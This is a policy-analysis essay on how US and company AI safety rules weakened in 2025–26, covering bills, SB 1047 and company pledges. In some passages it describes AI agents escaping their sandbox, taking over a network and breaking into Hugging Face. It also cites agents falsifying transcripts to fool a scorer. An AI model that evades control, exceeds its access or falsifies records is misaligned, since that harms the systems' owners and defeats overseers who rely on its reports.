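The best evidence about Anthropic's motives is a draft bill it gave to a few congressional offices, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026).

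Hashim (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* how hard it would be to use this power. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the bill did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The bill would also override state frontier laws and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

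Hashim did credit Anthropic's draft with some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill introduced in July, including better rules on company security and on models that escape. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and would change, and that the draft left out some of the company's goals (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI safety, was not satisfied, because he thought a company that offers lawmakers a weak template makes a strong law less likely.

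The draft would have protected Anthropic from the government more than from start-ups, which supports a different suspicion from the one Sacks raised. Amodei's November principles address some of the criticism by including licensed testers and a broader power to block models, but it is easier to write principles than a bill that would bind his own company.

### The bills before Congress

For a few days in September, a law seemed possible, although lawmakers wanted very different things. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) quoted the Senate majority leader, John Thune, as saying of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me".

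| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, with up to 20 years in prison for violators | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Require evaluations by outside bodies that meet set standards; override state frontier laws | Not passed; referred to two House committees in July |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Create a duty to prevent foreseeable harm; let officials block unsafe models; override state laws | Not passed |
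| Thune–Klobuchar | Require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them | Not passed |
| Cantwell's principles | Give the federal government a role in testing | A framework for legislation |

The Senate negotiators' draft would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

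The companies were also divided over the details. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself. Trump dismissed the warnings as the work of "negative forces". *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026) reported that Thune thought Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails, but a week later Trump settled for the voluntary White House Accord.

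Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said AI would be a top priority. They would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected a veto, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's latest proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

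### Did security language cost advocates their main argument?

Advocates disagree about whether they should have talked less about China and hackers and more about losing control of AI. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2025 that people who fear extinction should say so plainly, because politicians take the danger more seriously when the speaker doesn't sound embarrassed by it. ControlAI's success in getting British parliamentarians to sign a statement supports this view, although signing a statement is a much smaller commitment than voting for a law.

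The more cautious groups can point to laws in California, New York and Illinois that regulate frontier developers, while the Sanders–Casar ban has little chance of passing. Security arguments also suited an administration that distrusted the word "safety", and probably helped its testing centre survive.

This approach had drawbacks. Trump's June 2026 order covered only hacking ability and left out loss of control. Talking about China also strengthens the case against slowing down, because someone who accepts that America must stay ahead will ask why it should delay its own models. Amodei tries to solve this by combining limits on the pace of AI development at home with strict controls on chips for China, but Congress and the White House had already rejected one such control in 2025.

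Officials in Washington began asking companies to guard against loss of control only after AI agents had broken into outside systems, so neither camp can take much credit for putting the issue back on the agenda. Advocates who had already explained the danger were then better placed to explain what the incidents meant, and those with draft laws and allies in both parties had something for Congress to vote on.

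## Did the turn change the risk of catastrophe?

The turn probably raised the risk of catastrophe slightly compared with what it would have been if governments had kept their 2024 policies. It may have raised the risk much more compared with what it would have been if they had adopted the stronger rules under discussion that year. Any answer is a judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

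### Compared with what?

In the baseline, where policy does not change, Biden's order stays in force and frontier developers keep reporting their training plans, security measures and test results. The US AI Safety Institute keeps its name and instructions, and chip controls stay tight. The baseline also includes the Commerce Department's quarterly reporting rule, which the department had only proposed (AGORA, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), because it is the best guide to how the reporting duty would have worked.

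The stronger baseline adds the British bill that would have made testing agreements binding, California's SB 1047, and the shared risk thresholds that ministers at Seoul had wanted before the Paris summit. It also includes safety groups' requested changes to the reporting rule. Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, asked for fuller reports on red-team tests, a register of advanced chips and a confidential channel for employees to report dangers.

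The unchanged baseline assumes only that governments would have kept their existing policies, while the stronger one assumes that several would have passed new measures. California's governor had already vetoed one such measure. Anyone who blames the turn for the loss of these rules has to estimate how likely they were to pass without it.

### Would Biden's order have exposed the July 2026 break-in?

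The attack on Hugging Face offers a real test of the old rules. In August OpenAI published a technical report that dates the warning signs. The company's agents worked in isolated environments and could fetch software only through an internal service called Artifactory. They learned to use it to exchange messages and to get out of those environments.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Biden's order and the proposed rule | SB 1047 |
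|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory; an internal team notices at about this time | No duty to report the incident | Report arguably due within 72 hours |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff let the test continue | No duty to report the incident | Report arguably due within 72 hours |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory | No duty to report the incident | Report probably due by 8 July |
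| 8–13 July | Agents get out through another flaw and break into Hugging Face | No duty to report the incident | Report due once OpenAI discovers it |
| 15 July | OpenAI has not yet noticed the break-in | Quarterly notice due | Nothing new due |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects the break-in and discloses it | No duty to report the incident | Report due by 22 July |

Biden's order would probably have covered the models involved. Its reporting duty applied to training, so it included unreleased models above the computing threshold. An internal research model did most of the hacking, and OpenAI described it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models.

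Officials would also have received red-team results on finding and exploiting software flaws, which the text in the Federal Register required companies to report. OpenAI was measuring this ability when its agents got out. The Commerce Department would therefore probably have known that the models were good at hacking, but not that they were escaping.

The proposed rule would have required companies to notify the department each quarter of any large training run and to answer officials' questions within 30 days (Federal Register). The July notice would have been due two days after the break-in ended and four days before OpenAI noticed it. Even if officials had sent questions at once, the answers would not have been due until 14 August, more than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly.

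Officials might have learned something from the questions that followed April's notice if they had sent them late enough that the answers were due in June. But a company can only report what its managers know, and OpenAI wrote that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know about the message board or why it mattered.

The order would not have prevented the break-in either. It gave officials no power to stop a test, and they would have had less information than OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that even OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

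SB 1047 would have had a better chance of exposing the problem. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined safety incidents to include a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, or a critical failure of technical controls, if either "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm. A critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. According to Inside Global Tech, developers would have had to report an incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours of discovering it.

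If the internet access in May counted as an incident, California would have known about it roughly six weeks before the break-in. But OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that a few agents reaching the internet did not raise the risk of a disaster on that scale. That argument would have been much weaker after what staff found on 5 July, but a report on it would not have been due until 8 July, the day the agents got out again. The bill also did not forbid "reasonable evaluation" of a dangerous model, so the state might have received a warning without being able to stop the test.

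The weaker law that California passed a year later, SB 53, did not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that developers must tell the state only about incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. European rules may have a similar gap, because they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

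Revoking the 2023 order without a replacement made almost no difference to this incident, but California might have received an early warning if SB 1047 had become law instead of SB 53.

### How companies changed their own safety rules

The most direct evidence that the turn affected developers comes from Anthropic. In 2023 the company promised to apply stricter safeguards whenever a model reached certain dangerous capabilities, and to pause development if it could not. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the strictest safeguards were very hard for a company to achieve alone, and there was "an anti-regulatory political climate".

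A company has a reason to blame politics for a decision that also helps it commercially. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive who argued that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But the political and commercial explanations are connected, because a law binding every developer would have removed much of the worry about competitors.

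The change weakened Anthropic's policy by removing a promise, but it also made the policy more open. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* emphasised that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Anthropic also promised to report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances. Critics cared more about the lost promise. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's promises were worth much.

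Other developers moved in the same direction. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. The index is an independent rating of nine companies by seven experts, who give grades from A to F. The Future of Life Institute's summary lists these grades for the four highest-ranked companies:

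| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic had the best overall score, 2.66 out of 4.3, and that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts gave their lowest grades for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of much more capable systems.

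These grades are informed opinions, not measurements of danger. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on catastrophic risk, and its panel included Sneha Revanur, whose group Encode sponsored SB 53, so the panelists were probably harder to satisfy than the average expert. The ratings also did not decline uniformly. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Meta was among the worst performers in the previous edition. By July 2026, Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

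The experts also found that five companies had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. This suggests that the rules that survived the turn improved companies' written frameworks. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the same ratings that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

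The experts stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so they could not consider what companies did after the break-in. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and announced new security measures, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The company also plans to test its defences automatically, monitor more of its agents' reasoning and handle incidents through one central process. These measures improve daily practice, whereas a promise to pause matters only in an emergency. Nobody knows whether companies would have kept their promises to pause when pausing was most expensive, so it is hard to say how much withdrawing those promises reduced safety.

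### The other ways the turn could have mattered

International coordination on severe risks weakened, which raises the risk of catastrophe. The loss is small compared with the unchanged baseline, because the early summits had produced no binding duties, but larger compared with the stronger baseline, where shared thresholds would have given governments a common point at which to intervene. Technical work continued. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that government safety and security institutes had spread to more countries, though work on responsible AI was not keeping pace with deployment.

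Building data centres faster also raises the risk if capabilities then improve sooner than safeguards do. But private money paid for most of the construction, and Biden had supported it too, so the turn probably accounts for little of the extra computing power.

Looser controls on chip exports could have brought Chinese developers closer to the frontier, leaving American developers less time for testing. But China itself restricted imports of the chips, so this part of the turn probably increased the risk less than critics feared.

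Staff losses at the US institute raise the risk, because few people outside the companies can test a frontier model properly. But Britain's institute was growing quickly, so governments together probably had more testers at the end of 2025 than before the turn, though fewer of them in the United States, where most frontier developers work.

A backlash against the turn lowers the risk, but the turn should get little credit for that, because accidents mostly caused the backlash. The attempt to block state AI laws did create a broad coalition for regulation that outlasted the attempt. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that by autumn 2026 even OpenAI was asking for tougher rules in California. But OpenAI asked because its agents had broken out, which could equally have happened under Biden's policies.

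### A rough way to estimate what was lost

To estimate how much a lost measure would have reduced the risk, multiply three numbers:

share of total risk removed = chance the measure would have been in force × share of the risk it addresses × its effectiveness against that share

Suppose there was a 90% chance that Biden's reporting duty would have stayed in force, that it addressed half of the risk, and that it would have prevented 2% of that half. The duty would then have removed 0.9% of the total risk (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.009). This table compares the duty with a strong law that includes audits, incident reports and a power to intervene. All the numbers are illustrative.

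| Measure | Chance in force | Share of risk addressed | Effectiveness | Total risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 90% | 50% | 2% | 0.9% |
| Strong law | 30% | 60% | 20% | 3.6% |
| Strong law that was never likely to pass | 5% | 60% | 20% | 0.6% |
| Strong law with poor enforcement | 30% | 60% | 5% | 0.9% |
| Reporting duty that makes officials complacent | 90% | 50% | −2% | −0.9% |

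On these numbers, the strong law is worth four times as much as the reporting duty. If the law had only a 5% chance of passing, it would be worth less than the duty. A different judgement about how likely Congress or a British government was to act is therefore enough to reverse the ranking.

The last row represents Newsom's worry about "a false sense of security". A measure can do harm if people rely on it and relax other precautions. That seems unlikely with quarterly reports that few people would have read, but it is a real danger with an official certificate of safety.

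The break-in suggests that periodic reports have low effectiveness, because the trouble developed in weeks and OpenAI's managers did not understand it. Company records may also become less reliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The agents did this to fool an automated scorer rather than people, but it could also have misled an inspector who relied on those transcripts.

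Removing even a small share of the risk can be important. The median AI expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Removing 0.9% of that risk would lower it by 0.027 percentage points, which for eight billion people means about two million fewer expected deaths. The duty would also have cost companies very little.

Measures overlap, so their effects cannot simply be added up. The formula's share of risk should also exclude risks that other rules already cover, and the EU's AI Act applies to most of the same developers.

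### What forecasts add

Existing forecasts estimate the risk of catastrophe, but not how much of it is due to the turn. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. Both estimates predate the turn. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later panel that considered the same kind of catastrophe and answered many of its questions under different scenarios for AI progress. To isolate the effect of the turn, forecasters would have to estimate the risk both with and without the old rules.

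Forecasts of when AI will become very capable are more useful here, because they indicate how long governments have to change their minds. If the most dangerous systems are 20 years away, a future president can restore the reporting duty and the turn will have done little harm. But if those systems arrive in 2027, the rules that governments dropped or postponed in 2025 would have been in force by then.

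In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century. For software tasks that take a person eight hours, the median expert expected AI to succeed 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028.

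If those dates are right, there is time to repair most of the damage. But the forecasts may already be too slow. The panel answered before METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and by December the leading models often finished tasks that take a person a day. A model that is exceptionally good at hacking or biology could also be enough for a catastrophe, even if it doesn't outperform professionals at everything, and governments already worry about such models.

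### Three positions on the effect

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who sat on the safety index panel, thinks the danger has grown. He said that "the capabilities race has become more extreme" and that companies had backed away from their safety commitments. David Krueger, another panel member and a founding research director of Britain's institute, called the companies' lack of credible safety plans "scandalous". Both mainly blamed the companies. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise links that decision to governments, but competition also pushed the company to drop it, so the turn accounts for only part of the added risk.

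Newsom's case against SB 1047 leads to a different conclusion, that the turn made little difference because the old rules were weak. He was criticising a California bill, but Biden's order demanded much less of developers. The Hugging Face case supports this view of the order itself, though it is less convincing about the rules that might have followed. If the White House was right that heavier regulation would have followed, Trump cancelled the first step towards it as well as a weak reporting duty.

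Trump and David Sacks held that removing Biden's rules strengthened America's lead in AI and therefore its security. By the same argument, a larger lead reduces catastrophic risk because it gives defenders the best models first and keeps the most dangerous technology away from a hostile government. This argument has some merit, since American companies had the best hacking models in 2026 and Trump's June order was meant to give defenders early access to them.

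But the government could have had those defences and still kept the reporting duty. And a lead reduces the risk only if someone uses it to slow down and test. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over part of its network. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents escaped again the next day.
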